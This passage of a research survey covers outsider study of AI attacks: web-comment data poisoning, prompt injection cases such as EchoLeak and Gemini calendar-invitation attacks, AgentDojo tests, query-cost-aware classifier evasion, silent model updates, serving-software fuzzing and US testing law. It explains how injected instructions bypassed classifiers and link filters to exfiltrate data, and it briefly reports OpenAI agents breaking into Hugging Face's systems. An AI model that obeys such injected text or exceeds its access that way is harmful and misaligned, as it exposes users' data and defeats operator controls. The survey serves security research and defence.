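An attacker still has to get those documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered comments on web pages as a way in. They inserted poison into saved copies of pages, without posting anything, and ran the same cleaning steps that the developers of an open dataset use. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the poisoned comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

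0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Fewer than 7,000 of those pages would have comments, so a program that posts automatically could manage it. But the simulation didn't account for comments that a site's moderators or spam filter would delete. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

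The two studies from 2026 had conflicting results on whether size protects a model. Graf and colleagues used poison that made models favour one company over its competitor. Later training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. The question is open because the studies used different kinds of poison and measured success differently, and all their models were small by commercial standards. An outsider can't settle it on a commercial model without poisoning a company's real training data, which would harm its customers.

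### Assistants that mistake data for instructions

Poisoned data may take months to affect anyone, but prompt injection works while a person is using an assistant. An attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her unread email. The product combines her request, the developer's rules and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens for the model. If one email tells the assistant to do something else, the model has to work out from the wording and context that this sentence is something to summarise, not an order. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to language models having no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

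Conventional software can often keep instructions and data apart. A database can receive a command and a customer's name separately, so it treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. An assistant can't ignore every instruction in the text it reads, because its user may want it to carry out the tasks in her manager's email. This is one reason prompt injection is hard to define formally.

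### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. In January 2025 Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found a way to steal data through it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the team's account. The attacker only had to send an employee an email; he had no account at the victim's organisation and couldn't query Copilot himself.

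The employee didn't have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question about her work, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. The hidden instructions made Copilot put confidential information into a web address in its answer. Her software contacted that address automatically when it displayed the answer, which sent the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had three defences against this kind of attack, and all three failed. A classifier that looks for injected instructions missed the email because the text read like a message to a person. A filter that removes outside links didn't recognise one way of writing them. A rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from anywhere. The last two failures were ordinary software flaws outside the model, like those that Evtimov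 and colleagues had found in the code around other models.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't need to do anything. In June it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public register of software vulnerabilities, and said it knew of no case in which the flaw had been used against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

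Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world prompt injection of its kind that needed no click, though only researchers are known to have carried it out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar earlier attack on the same product, which also began with an email and ended with data in a web address, but the victim had to click the link. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Six months later, Aim Labs had found another way to get data out.

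OpenAI had a similar problem with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could make Deep Research search the user's inbox and send what it found to the attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so her employer's security software might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. By December the security company Radware had found ZombieAgent, a variant that worked through ChatGPT's connections to other apps. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed it on 16 December without explaining how.

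### Calendar invitations and Google's Gemini

An attacker can do more through an assistant that can act as well as read. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked three assistants based on Google's Gemini models: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. The attacker needed only an ordinary computer and the victim's email address, and didn't need to know anything about machine learning. The attacker sent the victim an email or calendar invitation, or shared a document, and the attack began when the victim asked the assistant about their messages, appointments or files.

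The paper covers 14 attack scenarios, and the researchers tested their attacks on their own accounts and homes. The hidden instructions made the assistant delete appointments, open a window, switch on a boiler, reveal the user's location through a web browser, and start a Zoom call that showed her on video. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android phones. Users can guard against some of the attacks by setting their calendars to show invitations only from people they know.

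Gemini uses separate components for the calendar and for home appliances. Google had foreseen the danger of one starting the other, so only a central model can start them. But the calendar component passes its output to the central model, and that output included the invitation's title, which contained the attacker's instructions. The central model then started the home component. An outsider would have trouble finding this weakness without testing the product, because it depends on what the components pass to each other.

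Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. These ratings combine the possible harm with the effort an attack takes, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against ordinary users. The team informed Google in February 2025. Before the work became public, Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that detect injected instructions. Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the working product.

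The fixes didn't end attacks through calendar invitations. In January 2026, The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* described another one, found by the company Miggo Security. When the user asked about her schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event. In many company calendars, the attacker could read that event. The data never left through an outside web address, so stricter handling of addresses didn't stop the attack. Google has since fixed this flaw too.

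### What simulated tests measure

Researchers can also study prompt injection without attacking a product. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo, a set of environments that simulate applications with invented emails, appointments and bank accounts. An agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and the data it has to read contains an attacker's instruction, such as to send money to the attacker's account. The researchers paired every user task with every attacker task in the same environment.

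| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker received the money. Some earlier tests used a language model as the judge, but an injected instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that researchers can also give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request to see whether it is capable of the task. Without this control, an agent could look secure only because it can't do what the attacker wants.

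This makes AgentDojo good for comparing models and defences under the same conditions. In 2024, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and a detector for injected instructions reduced this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak ones often failed at the attacker's task. AgentDojo also records how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, so a defence that blocks every email doesn't count as a success. The models tested in 2024 are now out of date, but researchers can repeat the tests on new ones. They can't repeat EchoLeak on the current Copilot because Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

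### What simulated tests miss

AgentDojo simulates an inbox and a calendar, but not the program that displays the agent's answer. In EchoLeak, the data escaped through that program after Copilot had finished writing. A researcher could add a display program to the simulation, along with a link filter and a list of approved sites, but she would have to know that one of those sites fetches content from anywhere. Aim Labs learned this only by examining Microsoft's product.

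Other flaws were just as specific. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a safeguard against leaks in the consumer version of Copilot that applied only to the first request. An attacker could bypass it by having Copilot do everything twice. Microsoft has fixed this. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports Rein Security's claim that a shopping assistant checked messages typed into its chat window more strictly than those typed into its search box. The company didn't name the retailer, so outsiders can't verify the claim. A simulation with a single input box couldn't have revealed such a gap.

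Attacks on products, by contrast, show that an attack can work, but rarely how often it does or which of two defences is better. A large public competition combined some of the advantages of both approaches by letting many people attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the test that the organisers built from their entries, with 2,679 successful attacks and 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. The organisers published only some of the attacks, but shared the full data with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Such a collection reflects human ingenuity better than a few standard attacks do, though it can't include flaws in products that weren't part of the competition.

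Newer simulations also make the ordinary tasks more realistic. *StepGuard* (2026) uses one called AgentDyn, in which some instructions from third parties are helpful. A defence that makes the agent ignore everything it reads in a document would do well on security in AgentDyn but fail at the user's task.

### Attacks and defences in 2026

Researchers were still finding serious injection flaws in major products in the summer of 2026. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported that a web page could make xAI's assistant, Grok, send a user's chats and personal information to an attacker. The instructions on the page were encrypted, so filters didn't recognise them, but Grok decrypted and followed them. The attack still worked when the report came out, although the researcher had disclosed the flaw in June. In the same week, a similar attack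 made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

People outside research have also begun to use prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies within 60 days. The companies put buttons on their websites that open an AI assistant and ask it to summarise the page, but also tell it to remember the company as a trusted source. How well this works varies between assistants. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for data from the user's computer, as part of its measures against abuse, and has said it will stop. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for prompt injection. The best-documented users so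 far are ordinary businesses looking for an advantage, like the advertisers who altered pornographic pictures to get past filters.

Most of the defences that companies have described either try to recognise injected instructions or limit the harm they can do. Classifiers try to recognise the instructions, but an attacker can get past a filter that only scans the text, as the encrypted web page shows. Confirmation requests and restrictions on web addresses limit the harm, so they can help even when the model is fooled. StepGuard, for example, has a second model check each action before the agent carries it out.

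Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping email from outsiders separate from internal documents, so that one message can't both give Copilot instructions and reach confidential files. Microsoft reportedly introduced an option that keeps Copilot from using outside email in some situations. This would block an attack like EchoLeak at the start, but an employee who turns it on may no longer be able to ask Copilot about a customer's email.

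## How do access, cost and silent updates limit the work?

The researchers who attacked Gemini through calendar invitations used their own accounts, so they could see what the assistant did but not its code or model. Most outsiders who test a deployed system have the same limited view. Every attempt costs them money or risks getting an account blocked, and the system may have changed by the time somebody else tries to check their results.

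### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists the tests that each kind of access allows. The paper covers audits, which are structured tests of an AI system for risks, but an attacker's tools depend on access in the same way. The table follows the paper's categories but separates labels from scores.

| Access | What the researcher sees | What she can do | What she still can't do |
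|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The final decision or text | Run prepared tests, attack by hand, try attacks built on other models | Tell whether a single failed attempt came close |
| Score | Probabilities as well | Keep the changes that move the score in her favour | Compute exact gradients |
| Partial internals | Some of the numbers inside the model | Depends on which numbers the owner shares | Examine the parts the owner withholds |
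| Full access to the model | All parameters and internal numbers | Use gradients, study how the model works, train it further | Examine the training data or the system around the model |

Even full access to a model doesn't include the source code, documentation, training data, deployment details or results of the company's own tests. Casper and colleagues call this further access "outside-the-box". A researcher would need it to find out, for example, whether a poisoned image had entered a training set.

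Casper and colleagues' main argument for deeper access is that queries can prove that a flaw exists but can't prove that there is none. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, she can compare many answers and report that she found no difference. With access to the model's internal numbers, she can also train a small classifier to detect from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't use the information. A failed attempt is stronger evidence than similar answers alone, but a better classifier might still succeed, and they acknowledge that the methods are imperfect.

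Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a result, as in the attack on Google Translate. If a refusal comes from a separate filter, the model may still be able to produce the harmful answer. Further training can expose such abilities, as when researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to recover memorised text.

Modest access has advantages too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for a useful audit, and notes that it works for any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and tests the system's actual behaviour. Gradients also help less with text than with images, and according to Rando and colleagues, people who write attacks by hand still find worse failures in language models than automated methods do. A skilled attacker with an ordinary account may therefore find more than a less skilled one with full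 access.

Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the company's servers without being able to copy the parameters. An auditor could develop her tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. She could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

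### Why some queries cost more than others

With only labels to go on, an attacker needs many attempts, and papers usually count them all equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is misleading when the target is looking for bad content. A user who uploads a holiday photo pays almost nothing for the query. If the system flags his picture as pornographic, it may suspend his account. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

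cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number the system flags. Every query costs c₀, and each flagged query costs an additional c_flagged, which is usually much larger than c₀.

Existing attacks get many of their queries flagged. One test ran five of them on an image classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the answer the attacker wanted to avoid. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. RayS, the attack that used the fewest queries, typically needed 328, of which 244 were flagged.

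Suppose a platform closes an account after 20 flagged queries. An attack that takes 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, would use up 5,000 / 20 = 250 accounts. A different attack might take 20,000 queries with only 1% flagged. It would look half as efficient in a paper that counted only queries, but it would use up only 10 accounts.

The "eggs" in the title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, while breaking as few eggs as possible. An attacker faces a similar problem. He has a forbidden picture and a heavily altered version that passes the detector, and he wants to find the point between them where the detector's answer changes, because it shows how small a change will still pass.

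Suppose he divides the range between the pictures into 1,000 steps. The fastest method is to test the middle, discard the half that can't contain the point, and repeat. This takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. He could instead start from the altered picture and move one step at a time towards the forbidden one. That may take 1,000 queries, but he can stop at the first flag. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flag, then small steps within the last large one. The table compares the methods' costs, counting an ordinary query as 1.

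| Method | Queries | Flagged | Cost if a flag costs 10 | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the range | 10 | 5 | 60 | 5,010 |
| One step at a time | up to 1,000 | 1 | up to 1,010 | up to 2,000 |
| Large steps, then small | up to about 63 | 2 | up to 83 | up to 2,063 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built slower searches like these into existing attacks and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the new attacks needed hundreds of times as many queries in total, so they make sense only if being flagged is much worse for the attacker than sending all those extra queries.

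The team also attacked a commercial detector of pornographic images, using 200 pictures. The original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The new version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If a platform restricted each account after seven flags, the original attack would take about 25 accounts and the new one about 12.

These account numbers are estimates. The detector's owner expected customers to send pornographic pictures and didn't penalise them for it. The figure of seven flags comes from Facebook's published rules, under which seven violations led to a one-day restriction. The researchers guessed from these rules and Twitter's that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Nobody outside the companies knows how strictly they apply such rules, and a patient attacker could reuse a restricted account the next day.

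### What the costs do to research

Researchers pay these costs too. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the few earlier label-only attacks on commercial systems used just three to five pictures each, because queries were expensive. Such a small test proves little about how often an attack works, because an attack that succeeds on half of all pictures would still succeed on all three pictures in about one test out of eight.

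The commercial detector was also harder to fool than the team's own models. It accepted only ordinary image files, whose colour values are whole numbers, while label-only attacks usually rely on much finer adjustments. Because they were limited to whole-number steps, the researchers had to allow changes of up to 32 levels, four times the usual limit of 8, and the changes were noticeable. This difficulty would not have appeared with a toy model that accepts any number between 0 and 1.

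Getting access can be harder than paying for queries. To test an attack on a social network itself, a researcher might need dozens of accounts under false names, which could break the network's rules even if she harmed nobody.

### Hosted models change without notice

A researcher who pays to test a hosted model may be unable to repeat her results, because the model runs on its provider's computers and the provider can change it, its hidden instructions or its filters at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers tell the public about such changes. All nine named particular versions of their models, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the version answering a query was the one described in the provider's safety report.

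A model can change while its name stays the same. Over 19 months, DeepSeek documented ten different releases under the name "deepseek-chat", which customers could request throughout. Chatbots are even less transparent, because none of the seven providers that ran one disclosed which dated version it was using. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, which customers don't get when they buy access directly from OpenAI.

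One person scored the providers, though a co-author checked the evidence. The scores cover only what providers disclose, so a company with a low score may keep excellent records internally, but outsiders can't use them. This secrecy isn't technically necessary. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, so a researcher can later check that she is using exactly the same one.

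Providers also withdraw models altogether. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own experiments, which had ended on 11 June 2026, and found that ten of the fifteen models it named were gone by 17 August. An earlier version of the study had called the models of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, inaccessible. The researchers later suspected that these models had taken too long to reason before answering, but they couldn't check because the models in the original test no longer existed.

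Security research can also be hard to reproduce, because publishing an attack gives the provider a reason to change the system. OpenAI's restriction on logit bias protected its models from an attack that anyone with a few hundred dollars could have run, but now nobody can repeat the original measurement of the models' width on the current service.

When an attack stops working, the reason is often unclear. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts in June and 18 of 100 in August. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty. If the change is real, the provider may have retrained the model, added a filter that detects the published wording, or sent the queries to a different version. Rando and colleagues conclude that frequent updates make it hard to measure progress against prompt injection in closed systems.

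Performance on ordinary tasks varies too. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly tested GPT models on predictions about materials and found that the size of their errors varied by up to 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5. Some of this variation may have come from randomness in the models rather than updates, but the researchers couldn't inspect the models to check.

### What good records can and can't repair

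Researchers can still record the exact version name, the date of every query, the settings, the full prompts, the raw outputs, and whether they used a chatbot, the developer's programming interface or another company's service. If they also send the same set of harmless questions each time they run the attack, a sudden change in the answers is a sign that the system has changed.

Raw outputs are especially valuable because other people can rescore them, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. For example, if a paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, a reader can check how many of those answers were harmful.

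But researchers can't use old outputs to test whether a new defence would have stopped the attack, or whether a slightly different prompt would have worked better. A version name also doesn't show which filters were active at the time. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can run a known version of an open model, which never changes unless its user changes it. A researcher can therefore repeat her experiment on an open model and publish both results. Others can then check her method, but not what she found on the commercial product.

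### Programmes, bounties and partnerships

Developers sometimes give selected outsiders more access. OpenAI, for example, set up a network of external testers and a challenge inviting people to identify possible misuse of its models. Casper and colleagues noted in early 2024 that, as far as was publicly known, such programmes had offered little more than queries and some documentation. These programmes help with fees and permission, but don't allow the deeper tests in the table above.

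Bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws under a company's rules. They give researchers a reason to look at the product and a way to reach the engineers who can fix it, but they usually reward only successful attacks. Someone who tries a published attack for a month and finds that it doesn't work has learned something useful about the product but is usually paid nothing. Bounty reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often attacks succeed.

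Working with a company can provide far better data, but researchers often give up some freedom to publish. OpenAI, for example, confirmed the widths of its models but asked Carlini's team to keep two of the widths secret. Readers of such a paper should know what the company could see, change or remove before publication.

### Running the product's software at home

Researchers can avoid many of these problems if the software that runs a product is public. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models for many users at once. The researchers installed both on their own machines, so they needed no provider's permission and put no customers at risk.

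These programs save time by processing requests together and reusing earlier calculations stored in a cache. If two requests begin with the same text, the program needs to process that text only once. A mistake in the cache can let one user's request affect another's answer, and a test that sends one question at a time won't reveal it.

The researchers looked for such mistakes by fuzzing, or automatically trying many varied inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers vary the content of a single input, but theirs also varied the timing of many requests so they overlapped, competed for memory or stopped halfway. When the fuzzer found something suspicious, it replayed the same sequence under controlled conditions to rule out ordinary randomness. It ran for eight hours on each program and found 15 potential vulnerabilities. The programs' developers have confirmed ten, and two have numbers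 in the public register of software flaws.

One flaw let an attacker's request corrupt the answers to other people's maths problems. The corrupted answers still looked fluent and confident, so a user would have had no warning. However, the attacker couldn't control what the wrong answer would be. Three completely different attack texts produced exactly the same corrupted output.

Another flaw let a single user almost stop the service for everyone else. Before the attack, the median wait for the first piece of an answer to other users' requests was about 12 milliseconds. During 47 minutes of interference, only 16 requests received anything, typically after about 19 seconds. The server reported no errors, and its speed returned to normal when the attack ended. On a public service, the same experiment would have left paying customers without answers for most of an hour.

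Local testing also makes the results easier to check, because others can install the same version and replay the same requests. But most of the tests used a very small model on a single processor, and a large provider may run a modified version with extra limits on each customer. The study is strong evidence of flaws in the two programs, but Zhao and colleagues didn't show that an attacker could exploit those flaws on any company's service. The method requires public software, so it wouldn't have worked for Copilot or Gemini.

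### What developers had delivered by late 2026

As models become more capable, companies have more reason to limit what the public can do with them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that a developer may make a model that is very good at hacking refuse such tasks from the general public, or may postpone a release if tests reveal bad behaviour. A refusal meant to stop criminals can also block a security researcher who wants to test her own software, because the model can't easily verify who she is.

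In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The promises followed several incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies have since kept their promises to different degrees.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may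 dispute in public. Other evaluators get less. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Accenture was already one of Anthropic's business partners. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

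OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will also examine unreleased OpenAI models.

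OpenAI's pilot gives outside assessors less access than Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo and will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on one topic, OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilot falls short of that promise.

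Time can limit an investigation as much as permission does. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI's new assessments involve four months on site, which should allow a more careful study, but they had not yet produced reports when OpenAI announced them.

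Both companies choose their own evaluators, so the agreements don't help a university researcher with an ordinary account. OpenAI's announced topics also mainly concern how its models behave and whether its safeguards would detect misbehaviour. Finding flaws like EchoLeak, which arise when a finished product reads a stranger's email, will probably still depend on people who test the product from outside.

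## Is it legal to test a system one does not own?

People who test finished products from outside often do so without the owner's permission. In the United States, a researcher who sends queries from her own account is much less likely to be committing a crime than she would have been before 2021. But she may still break a contract, and the company can close her account. She takes a greater legal risk if she damages a system, gets around a technical barrier or obtains other people's data. Laws differ between states and countries, so anyone planning risky work usually needs a lawyer.

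### What the main US hacking law forbids

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Two of its provisions matter most for attacks on machine learning. The access provision, section 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. The damage provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The law covers practically every computer connected to the internet. An offender can face criminal charges and can also be liable to anyone who suffered damage or loss.

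*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applies both provisions to attacks on an imaginary image-recognition service. The attacker is a paying customer who can send queries and see the answers. He has accepted terms of service based on Google's, which forbid reverse engineering, disrupting the service, building databases from its content and making derivative works.

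At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about when such a customer exceeds authorized access. The narrow reading, which applied in New York and California, required him to obtain information that he was not allowed to see for any purpose, which in practice meant getting past a technical barrier. The broad reading, which applied in Illinois, Massachusetts and Texas, also covered using permitted access for an improper purpose, such as one that the terms of service forbid.

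| Attack | Violates access provision (narrow reading) | Violates access provision (broad reading) | Violates damage provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model extraction | No | Possibly | No |
| Inferring private training data | No | Possibly | No |
| Making the model do an unintended task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Exploiting ordinary software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

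Evasion only makes the model give a wrong answer. It bypasses no barrier, breaks none of the assumed terms and leaves the system working as before. Extraction also uses only ordinary queries, though a court that followed the broad reading might call it reverse engineering. Poisoning is more serious because corrupting a model probably impairs its integrity, even if the attacker only uses a feedback button that every customer has.

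These are predictions about how courts would rule, and they depend partly on the service's terms. Many AI companies now forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, so evasion could easily breach terms written today. Siva Kumar and colleagues also didn't consider prompt injection. An attacker who makes an assistant send him somebody else's email obtains private data he wasn't allowed to see, so he couldn't rely on their reassuring conclusion about evasion.

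### What the Supreme Court changed in 2021

The Supreme Court settled much of the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, searched a police database for information to sell and was convicted under the access provision. The Court overturned the conviction, holding that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files or databases, that are off limits to him. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so searching it for an improper purpose didn't violate the provision. The Court warned that the government's interpretation would criminalize a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity."

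Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted this result and argued that it would improve security. A law that enforces terms of service mainly deters researchers who would report the flaws they find, because criminals ignore the terms. Companies that can't rely on their terms also have more reason to build technical protections.

After the ruling, the narrow reading became the better guide nationwide. However, the Court explicitly left open whether a contract can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can. The case didn't concern the damage provision, so it didn't change the risk for someone who poisons a company's model.

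### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its definition, quoted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must design the work to avoid harm and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The policy also directs prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

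It is unclear how much the policy changed in practice. Insurance Journal (2022) called the fear of prosecution largely theoretical, but added that lawyers and activists could point to many cases in which they thought prosecutors had misused the law. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official who helped develop the policy, said in a talk that the department had never wanted to prosecute such research, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the security-research project Disclose.io.

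Under the Justice Department's policy, a company can still sue a researcher under the CFAA, and state prosecutors can still enforce their states' own computer-crime laws. The department can also withdraw the policy without asking Congress. In *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (reposted by Dissent, 2022), Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the policy but said it didn't go far enough.

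Another gap especially affects AI research, because someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, or can be talked into writing hate speech, may not be looking for a "security flaw". Longpre and colleagues had to extend the department's definition to cover such work. In April 2024, *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms* (McLaughlin, 2024) reported that security experts wanted the department to protect people who test AI in good faith.

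### Copyright law and the exemption that AI researchers didn't get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Companies can sue under it, and wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers already have an exemption, and in 2024, researchers who study flaws in AI systems other than security vulnerabilities tried to get one.

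Jonathan Weiss filed the petition to allow research into biases in generative AI. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the exemption would also have let researchers share their findings and methods. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC) and a group of academics supported it in their *Ex Parte Letter Class 4* (2024), arguing that researchers were avoiding such work because they lacked the protection that security researchers had.

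The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her finding that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns", because the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms. A company that dislikes a study of its chatbot can suspend the researcher's account without using copyright law, and an exemption wouldn't force it to restore the account. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration disagreed and supported an exemption similar to the one for security research.

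Perlmutter's reasoning is narrow and doesn't mean that testing a chatbot for bias violates section 1201. But researchers who have to get around a technical measure to do it have no exemption specific to their work. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help.

The next round began in 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions until 24 August, and its *NewsNet* (2026) announced a notice of proposed rules on 28 October. The September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports four petitions to renew the exemption for security research. If the Librarian renews it, it will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The simplified renewal procedure applies only to existing exemptions, so supporters of an exemption for bias research would have to make their case again.

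### Terms of service and suspended accounts

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, and with lawyers who advise them. The interviewees mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, including the CFAA and the DMCA. Studying a system often requires steps that break its terms of service.

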